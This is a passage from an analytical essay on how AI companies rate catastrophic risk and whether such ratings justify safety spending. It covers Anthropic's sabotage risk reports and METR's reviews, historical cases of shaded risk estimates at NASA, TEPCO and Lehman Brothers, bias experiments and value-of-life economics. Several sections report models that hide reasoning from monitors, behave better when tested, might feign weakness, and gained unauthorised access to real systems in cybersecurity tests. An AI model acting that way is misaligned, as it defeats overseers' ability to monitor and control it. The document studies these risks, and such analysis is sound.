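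Anthropic's case also requires that the eight listed routes cover the important dangers, which Mowshowitz disputes. He argues that a company that prepares for eight listed dangers has shown little about how well it would handle a ninth, because it chose its safeguards with those eight in mind. He also objects that the analysis leaves out damage a model might cause incidentally while pursuing another aim, which he thinks recent incidents at OpenAI have shown to be a real danger.

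The February summary gives no probability or time horizon for its four ratings. The report does quantify the size of one danger. It classes sabotage as having a very large impact if it would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about 50% or more. But the definition doesn't give a starting likelihood, and a 50% increase from 1 in 100 adds a hundred times as much risk as a 50% increase from 1 in 10,000.

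The words do not form a precise scale either. Anthropic rated three of the four threats "very low", sometimes with a qualification, but summed up all four as "low". In its review of the pilot, METR used both "low" and "very low" for the same risk. The change from "very low" to "low" in August therefore shows that the rated risk rose, but not by how much.

This is a serious gap for a spending decision. The $20 million programme in the earlier example, which removes a tenth of the risk of a $500 billion loss, breaks even if the chance of that loss over ten years is 1 in 2,500. A careful person could use "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000, which would make the programme worth its cost, and another could use it to mean 1 in 100,000, which would not.

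Readers also need to know which risk a rating describes. Anthropic assesses both "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers, and "absolute" risk, which the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk can be low only because other companies already sell models that are just as dangerous. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting absolute risk too, because a company that considered only marginal risk could call its contribution small however dangerous the industry became.

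### What METR accepted and what it found weak

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall rating and with the assessment of all nine routes. It accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The reviewers thought a model might act on a bad goal "instinctually", without writing down any thought that a monitor could catch. They considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because its abilities were limited.

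METR disputed some of the supporting arguments too. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then give it less access and fewer chances to do damage. METR replied that such a model might want to mislead researchers about the pace of progress, or wait for a better opportunity. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, so that readers could tell what would change the conclusion. The process improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems, and the final version listed three.

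Anthropic published a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the risk rating of "very low but not negligible", but found that several sub-claims needed more analysis and experiments to support them. METR's main concern was that a model may recognise when it is being tested and behave better than usual. METR also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It wrote that it was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

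The absence of known incidents later turned out to be weaker evidence than it seemed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. The case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It happened in a test without the usual safeguards, so it does not contradict METR's point about public use, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known when it was written to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated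 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

METR was most critical of the February rating for automated research. As METR describes it, Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, the risk that it would automate any kind of research was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so a survey of staff became important evidence. METR found the survey too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor, and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

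Two reviews of the August report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

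METR had much more access when it assessed automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Outsiders cannot fully check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

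METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic's low ratings is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent them, because METR saw non-public material and was willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the reports themselves justify the ratings, because in the two February reviews METR relied partly on facts missing from Anthropic's argument.

### What a rating permits

In February, Anthropic concluded from its four low risk ratings that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test, by keeping our company in position" to do potentially beneficial things, such as showing that safer practices are workable and informing the world about AI. Anthropic thus used the low ratings as a reason to keep building and selling models, a much bigger decision than whether to buy one safeguard.

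Other decisions depend on whether a model's abilities reach a threshold. Anthropic's stronger protections, called ASL-3, include the biological-weapons filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and controls against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In February the company still sold Claude Sonnet 4 under lighter protections, called ASL-2, because that model knew noticeably less biology and chemistry.

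OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also tie safeguards to thresholds. In the frameworks they published in 2025, the main ones worked like this:

| Company | Threshold | What the company could postpone until a model reached it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability: the model could make existing routes to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, easier | Safeguards strong enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and matching security controls |
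| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alerts | A formal case that release is acceptably safe, and higher levels of security for model weights |
| Meta | "High" risk: the model would help significantly towards a catastrophe | Withholding release until the remaining risk is "moderate", and limiting access to a core team with protection against theft |

Like Anthropic, all three used words rather than numbers to rate the risk that remained after safeguards. A "moderate" rating from Meta cannot be ranked against a "low" one from Anthropic, because the companies assess different dangers and define the words differently. Outside assessors can partly overcome this problem by examining several companies together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside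 the companies would start operating without permission.

Thresholds make sense when a safeguard is useless for weaker models. They are harder to justify for securing model weights, because a company cannot recall a stolen file and may need a long time to build strong defences. A company that starts building them only when its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold could have a dangerous model on its servers before the defences are ready.

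Uncertainty about a model's risk rating has led two companies to apply more protection. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology for similar reasons.

### What companies spend

There is no well-established figure for the share of money, staff or computing power that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta devoted to safety in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's February report has sections on threats, safeguards and the benefits of the company's work, but none on what the safeguards cost.

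Figures for total AI spending are much easier to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as showing about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power and $131 billion in hand. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. These sums show that leading companies could afford a great deal of safety work, but not whether they do too little of it.

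Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the biological-weapons filters made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models, which is the best recent figure for a single safeguard. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October Amodei listed other steps he considered costly, including support for a California safety law, a delay to the release of Mythos and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei gave no cost figures for the law or the delay, and a gift to such a fund is not a safety budget.

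Safety staff are hard to count because it is unclear who qualifies. Elon Musk has said that his company xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. The number of safety staff at such a company could be counted as zero or as its entire workforce. Filters are also hard to classify because the same filter can prevent a catastrophe and protect the company's reputation.

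In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than humans. It disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported from several unnamed sources that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. OpenAI did not justify this failure to fund safety work by calling the danger unlikely. When it made the pledge, it warned that AI much smarter than humans could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade.

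### Did low ratings cause the deferrals?

Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest case of a low risk rating leading to weaker protection. Anthropic kept the model under lighter safeguards, citing its weaker abilities. That decision may well have been sound, because filters and theft controls prevent less harm when a model has less knowledge that could be dangerous. To confirm this, one would need to know what the stronger protections would have cost and how much risk they would have removed.

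Anthropic also seems to have put off some safeguards against new types of biological and chemical weapons because it considered the risk low, though this case is more doubtful. In February, it rated the risk "low, but with substantial uncertainty", listed monitoring as the only current safeguard and mentioned filters as a possibility for later. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons. Any deferral was only partial, because Opus 4.6 already had filters against help with known weapons.

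The August rating for automated research led Anthropic to defer additional safeguards, a decision METR has reason to question. Anthropic said its models did not meet the threshold for these safeguards because AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might have crossed the early warning threshold. Whether Anthropic should have moved to the next stage of precautions therefore depended on the threshold, not on the rating, which both accepted. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic had also reworded this threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz found the new wording acceptable, though he expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

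Low ratings have sometimes led to more safety work. After the pilot, Anthropic changed its training methods to make its models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. It responded to a rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models" by calling for faster progress on safeguards. During the eleven-month gap in the biological-weapons filters, Anthropic failed to run a safeguard it had already paid for, but there is no sign that anyone left the filters off because the risk seemed small.

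The companies' own reasons for their largest decisions have little to do with low probability. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and that it had to loosen some of its earlier commitments to slow down or stop because it needed flexibility. Mowshowitz interprets the stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. These arguments are about competition and would apply even if the danger were considerable.

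The cost-benefit test in the February report combines the premise that risk is low with the premise that Anthropic can do good by remaining a leading company. If both are true, they support continuing to develop AI, but they do not show that Anthropic's safety budget is large enough. A company can be right to continue and still be passing up safeguards that would prevent more harm than they cost.

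## Do organisations shade their estimates to avoid spending?

An AI company that rates the risk from its own models as "very low" can spend less on safeguards if other people accept the rating. It therefore has a reason to shade the figure, but that is not evidence that it does. A motivated estimate is a probability shifted towards what suits the person or organisation giving it, whether through a deliberate lie or a convenient belief sincerely held.

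Older industries offer better evidence than AI because their disasters have already happened and investigators have examined the records. Somebody clearly shaded an estimate in only one of the three cases considered here, at NASA, where managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle far below their engineers' estimate. The Japanese power company TEPCO received an alarming tsunami calculation for its Fukushima plant and asked for more research. Analysts at Lehman Brothers put a defensible probability on a housing crash, and the bank carried on as before.

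### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on one flight ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figure and managers the lower one. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

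Estimates of main engine failure show the same spread in more detail. NASA's management claimed a probability of 1 in 100,000, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. The NASA engineers who reported to that management estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The people with the most to lose from a high figure gave the lowest estimates, though four estimates are too few to prove a pattern.

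NASA had a historical record for solid-fuel rockets and chose not to use it for the Shuttle's boosters. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

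At least once, someone at NASA replaced an unwelcome risk estimate. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) reports that a contractor studying Shuttle risk found that solid boosters failed about 1 time in 40. The study's sponsor at NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 instead, or even 1 in 10,000, and called this engineering judgement. An Air Force review found no quantitative justification for the change and judged that the record suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

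Jones traces the habit to the Moon landings. An early Apollo calculation predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" if the public saw them, and the agency cancelled its probabilistic risk assessment. The Shuttle's designers later worked without a probabilistic risk assessment. To save money and weight, they left out the crew escape and launch abort systems that earlier spacecraft had carried, and they put the crew next to the fuel tanks instead of above them. Jones calls the Apollo decision the ultimate cause of the loss of both *Challenger* and *Columbia*. That is a strong claim, because designers with a good estimate but the same budget might have made the same choices.

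Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they had hardly been talking to their engineers. Some evidence supports each explanation. A NASA employee recalled having to argue that the Shuttle would be cheaper than any other launcher, because saying the wrong thing might kill the programme. But NASA's chief engineer still put the risk at around 1 in 100,000 after the accident, when NASA could no longer use the figure to reassure anybody.

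Feynman also described how a group can become falsely confident without anyone lying. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. Because a test seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant something had gone wrong. NASA also loosened its definition of failure for the engines' turbine blades. Aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman thought people made these changes "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that flights could go ahead on schedule.

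The Shuttle's software did not suffer from this, although the agency and its budget pressures were the same. A separate team tested every program as a sceptical customer would, and took each error it found seriously. Managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests to save money, which Feynman opposed. The contrast suggests that financial pressure distorts judgement most where it is nobody's job to disagree.

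The engineers' figure may also have been too low, so self-interest may not have been the only source of error. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the danger of the early flights using what NASA had learned over thirty years, and found that it had barely fallen over the first 25. According to a press report on collectSPACE, a space history website, the chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. If those figures are right, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about ten, and NASA had only a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

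### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, cut its power and led to meltdowns. In 2002 a government research body had published a long-term assessment of earthquakes. Greens Japan, a small political party, reports in *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025) that the assessment gave about a 20% chance, within 30 years, of a tsunami-causing earthquake of around magnitude 8 somewhere along a broad stretch of the Pacific coast that included the sea off Fukushima. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used the assessment to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's summary, the prosecution's case concerned a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level, which was 10 metres above the local reference level.

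TEPCO's management did not build a sea wall. It cited disagreement among experts, referred the question to a learned society, and took no measures in the meantime. *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear organisation CNIC, adds that executives delayed and rejected measures that employees had asked for and the company's executive committee had approved.

Nobody at TEPCO had to produce a low number for this to happen. The executives received a high one and demanded more proof of it. Such a demand can be honest, because earthquake forecasting is difficult and the experts did disagree. It is motivated if the company would have accepted a *reassuring* calculation without sending it away for review. That comparison would be the best evidence of motive, and the Japanese courts did not have to make it. They had to decide whether the forecast was reliable enough to oblige the executives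 to act, and they disagreed:

| Date | Court and case | View of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial | Doubtful that it was objectively reliable | Acquittal |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' suit | Considerable scientific reliability | Four executives to pay ¥13.3 trillion |
| 5 March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal trial | Doubts about its credibility | Acquittal stands |
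| 6 June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit | Not pressing enough to require immediate measures | Damages overturned |

The 2022 judges held that a nuclear accident could bring about the collapse of the country, and that operators therefore had a duty to prevent one even if the possibility was remote (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). In 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025) and that the forecast was not "pressing data" (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

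The High Court did not think the danger trivial. Greens Japan, which condemned the ruling, reports that the judges also mentioned a possible national collapse and said the executives should bear a heavy *social* responsibility. Japan Press Weekly (2025), a Communist Party newspaper, reports that the Supreme Court in the criminal case doubted the credibility of the assessment behind the 15.7-metre estimate. U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* says the two civil courts disagreed mainly over whether the forecast was reliable, and notes that civil liability requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

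These rulings settle what the law required of the executives, but not whether they judged well. A forecast can be too doubtful to make inaction unlawful and still justify spending money. Suppose a manager gave the assessment only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and assigned the sea off Fukushima a quarter of its 20%. That leaves a probability of 0.5% over 30 years. If the loss to the company is the ¥13.3 trillion that the district court awarded, the expected loss is still about ¥67 billion. That might not pay for a sea wall, but it could pay for cheaper precautions such as waterproofing the rooms with the emergency power equipment. TEPCO's management had reason to discount the forecast, but it acted as if the forecast had no chance of being right.

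### Lehman Brothers

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers described five possible futures for American house prices and gave each a probability. They wanted to know how securities made from subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) would perform in each. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the figures but refers to the firm only as "Bank B".

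| Scenario | House prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% |
| Unnamed | Rise 8% a year | 15% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% |

Prices later fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. The analysts had estimated the losses from such a fall well. They predicted losses of 17.1% of the money lent, and market estimates from 2008 for similar securities implied 17% to 22%. But they did not discuss the consequences of a meltdown, although their tables implied widespread defaults and downgrades even among highly rated securities.

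The forecast as a whole was optimistic, although a single crash cannot show that the 5% probability was wrong. It gave an 80% chance to price growth of at least 5% a year, whereas the economist Robert Shiller had calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Löffler (2008) applied standard statistical models to the price data available in 2005 and obtained stress scenarios worse than the actual fall, at probabilities that banks say they plan for. He concludes that either risk managers had not used their tools or their superiors had overruled them.

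Even a 5% chance was high enough to warrant action. For an investor with a small holding, the meltdown added only 5% of 17.1%, or about 0.9% of the money lent, to the expected loss, and a slightly higher interest rate would cover that. But a bank that had borrowed heavily to hold such assets faced close to a 1 in 20 chance of ruin. Lehman did not cut back. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the collapse, reported in 2010 that from 2006 the firm had put more of its own capital at risk and repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits. Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

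The wider industry's choices of data and models gave it many ways to stay optimistic. Most of its mortgage databases went back only to about 1998 and contained no sustained fall in house prices. Analysts at another bank declined to project losses for price growth below 2.5% a year because they had no data to support a projection. Gerardi and colleagues found that property records from Massachusetts, where prices had fallen by more than 20% around 1990, would have supplied much of the missing data, but as far as they could tell few in the industry used them. They add that a forecaster could stay optimistic by choosing the version of a model that gave the lowest default rate.

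Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, made an error that happened to suit the issuers who paid for its ratings. It studied a scenario in which house prices fell by 30% on the coasts and 10% inland, predicted losses of 5.8%, and expected no downgrades among investment-grade securities. Analysts at one bank objected that the predicted losses were less than half their own figure for the same scenario. Banks also profited from the mortgage business, yet their analysts mostly got the losses right, so an outsider could not have worked out whose numbers to distrust from who stood to gain.

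Securitisation managers who secretly expected a housing crash would have been careful with their own money. The economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong used this idea in a 2014 study that compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in the securitisation business with those of 400 analysts who covered company shares and 400 lawyers. Between 2004 and 2006 the securitisation managers neither sold in time nor held back from buying, and some groups aggressively increased their housing investments. This is good evidence against the theory that they knew the market was about to collapse and sold bad securities anyway. It does not rule out wishful thinking, because someone who has come to believe a convenient forecast will also rely on it when buying a house.

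### Experiments on convenient beliefs

Unlike historical cases, experiments can show what the same people would have believed if they had had nothing to gain, because the experimenter decides who benefits from which answer.

In experiments, wanting an outcome has little effect on the probability people assign to it. The psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl pooled the experiments on this "desirability bias" in a 2007 meta-analysis. In the most common design, people see a deck with a known share of marked cards, learn that a marked card will win or lose them money, and predict whether the next card will be marked. Across studies, they consistently predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. When the experimenter asks for a probability instead, little of the effect remains. Krizan and Windschitl found few experiments on events outside games of chance, so the result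 may not carry over to engineering or finance. If it does, a company that asks its staff whether a model has crossed a danger threshold will get more biased answers than one that asks for the probability that it has.

Fear seems to distort judgement more than hope does. In 2024 the economist Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported experiments in which people identified visual patterns, knowing that some patterns might bring an electric shock. They were significantly worse at recognising the patterns that threatened a shock. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out, and paying people more for correct answers did not significantly reduce it. A wrong answer made the wait more comfortable but did not protect them from the shock. Evidence about AI catastrophe is frightening and ambiguous, so these experiments resemble an AI company's situation more closely than a card game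 does. However, the participants were individuals, not committees with access to outside advice.

The largest effects come from experiments in which people take a side. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed a series of them in 1997. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident, with up to $100,000 at stake. Both sides read the same file and could earn a bonus by correctly predicting what a real judge would award. On average, the plaintiffs predicted about $14,500 more than the defendants did.

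A second version of the experiment varied when people learned which side they were on. If they knew before reading the file, the gap between the two sides was about $18,600, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. If they found out only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. People apparently read the evidence differently once they know what they want it to show. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the rate of failure to settle from 35% to 4%. Telling people that bias exists helped much less, because they took the warning to apply to the other side.

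People also neglect unlikely disasters when doing so is against their own interests. In the 1970s, the economist Howard Kunreuther surveyed homeowners in flood- and earthquake-prone areas. Many had no insurance, even where the government subsidised it. He concluded that people tend to treat a probability below some personal threshold as if it were zero. In a 2001 study he ran with Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman, participants judged a chemical plant about equally dangerous whether the annual chance of a deadly accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. They could tell these risks apart only when given detailed comparisons, for example with car accidents.

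Kunreuther recommended stating the risk of a flood over 25 years instead of one, so that it no longer looks negligible. The homeowners he studied gained nothing from underestimating floods, so a manager who ignores a 1 in 1,000 risk may be making the same mistake rather than protecting the budget. A clearer presentation may correct that mistake, but someone with a stake in the answer can misread even a clear one.

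### Do AI estimates follow the money?

There is little direct evidence that people's estimates of AI risk depend on their employer or their shares. Nobody seems to have published the ideal study, which would track the same people's estimates as they joined companies, received shares and left. Individual examples point in both directions. Jensen Huang, who gave the 0% figure for 2030, sells the chips that AI runs on. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who runs a $3 billion AI company, also says he is not worried. But Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

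Some of the most worried people have left AI companies at considerable cost. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably also giving up millions, because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. A large financial stake evidently did not convince either man that the risk was low. Such departures also make comparisons of current and former staff misleading. If the most worried employees leave, those who stay will give lower estimates on average, even if money has never changed anyone's mind.

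Critics of the high estimates suspect bias in the opposite direction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to selection effects in who becomes an AI researcher or a forecaster. They argue that a high probability of doom has become a way for people who work on AI safety to signal commitment to the cause. They also worry that the published medians of the 2022 forecasting tournament will pull later forecasts towards them, since a forecaster rewarded for predicting other people's answers can repeat the known ones. This effect could preserve an error in either direction.

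Safety researchers also have financial interests, because their budgets and donations depend on other people taking the danger seriously. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs a council of advisers to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". There is little direct evidence that funding raises safety researchers' estimates, and just as little that owning shares lowers the estimates of company staff.

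A more common accusation in 2026 is that AI companies profit from warning about the dangers of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that experts, analysts and former government evaluators think the two companies want public favour and a say in the rules, at a time when both need to attract investors before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. However, a short pause before a share sale might also be good publicity.

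Alexander replied to these charges in October 2026 with three arguments. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who began warning publicly about AI in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. This evidence shows that concern is widespread among people with no company to promote, but it does not quite show that they are as concerned as company employees, because he gives no matching survey of employees.

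His second argument, about timing, is the most persuasive. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was debating the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. As an OpenAI employee in 2017, he warned publicly of an arms race that would push safety aside, and he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent one. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei was worried before he founded Anthropic, so he cannot have invented the concern to sell its products. But the early record does not include the probability he gave, so we cannot tell from it whether his estimate has since risen or fallen.

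Alexander's third argument is that frightening the public would be a very stupid way to promote a product. The argument is plausible when applied to the public but less so when applied to investors, who might take a product's danger as a sign that it is powerful.

His reply is about warnings of AI danger in general, not a company's ratings of its own models. A company could benefit from saying both that AI is extremely dangerous and that its own systems are safe, so Amodei's sincerity in 2013 is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's "very low" ratings are right. METR's reviews are better evidence.

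### Telling a motivated estimate from an honest one

The date of an estimate is often the easiest thing to check. If a company wrote down a probability before it knew what the safeguard would cost, the cost cannot have influenced the number. The lawsuit experiments support this test, since most of the gap between the two sides disappeared when people read the evidence before learning which side they were on. At Fukushima, the 15.7-metre calculation existed before TEPCO's management decided what to do, and the executives objected to the forecast once it implied expensive construction. That order is suspicious but proves nothing, because people usually examine a forecast closely only when something depends on it. A company can avoid this ambiguity by agreeing in advance on what evidence it will accept and applying the same standard to welcome and unwelcome results.

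If an organisation shades its estimates to avoid spending, those estimates should also fall as the cost of a safeguard rises. The chance of a catastrophe without the safeguard does not depend on its price, so a company can test for this bias by giving two groups of staff the same evidence about a threat, telling one group that the proposed programme costs $2 million and the other that it costs $200 million, and asking both for the probability of disaster if the company does nothing. If the second group's answers are clearly lower, the price is influencing them. The test can miss some bias, because people may take a high price as a sign that the threat is serious and give higher answers. Outside an experiment, changes in definitions deserve the same attention as changes in numbers. NASA's managers could keep their probability the same because the agency had changed what counted as a failed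 turbine blade, and an AI company can do the same by rewording the threshold that triggers a safeguard.

Another check is to compare an estimate with those of disinterested outsiders, if any can be found. The managers' figure for the Shuttle boosters failed this check, because the contractor and the Air Force both arrived at figures hundreds or thousands of times higher. Agreement is weaker evidence when the outsiders share the insiders' data. In 2005, analysts at competing banks agreed that a national fall in house prices was unlikely, but most of them were using databases that contained no such fall. Independence is also a matter of degree, since even METR depends on Anthropic for much of its information.

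These checks apply equally to high estimates. A safety team that asks for $20 million stands to gain from a high estimate, so it should also record its probability before the budget round begins.

An estimate that fails the checks may still be correct, since the true figure sometimes suits the financial interests of the people giving it. The sensible response is to give the estimate little weight and look for better evidence, without assuming that the real figure must be much higher or that a critic's figure is right. The Shuttle's engineers had less reason than their managers to understate the risk, but their estimate of 1 in 100 was still about ten times too low for the early flights, according to NASA's later analysis.

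## How much spending does a small probability justify?

To compare the cost of a safety programme with the lives it might save, a government has to put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Economists who have done this for AI give estimates of justified spending that range from zero to most of the world's consumption. They disagree more about how much of the risk spending can remove than about the probability of disaster.

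### The value of a statistical life

The usual price put on preventing a death is the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain how researchers calculate it. Suppose people will pay an average of $1,000 each to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

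To estimate the value of preventing one death, some researchers ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Others infer it from behaviour, such as what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million per death prevented, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. Academic work on AI risk often uses a round $10 million.

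The value of a statistical life reflects how much money people would trade for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per head, about $85,000, but it is a single sum for the whole risk, equal to $10,000 a year over ten years. Spending the full amount is justified only if it eliminates the risk completely.

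### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model to answer the question in the title of his paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones suggests the comparison as a way to do the calculation, without claiming that 4% was the right amount for Covid.

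In the model, a typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk of extinction, *x*. The risk is a single event at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline. Its probability, *δ*(*x*), falls as spending rises. If the person survives, the rest of life has a value *V*, which the factor *β* discounts because it lies in the future. The person chooses *x* to maximise

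*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*,

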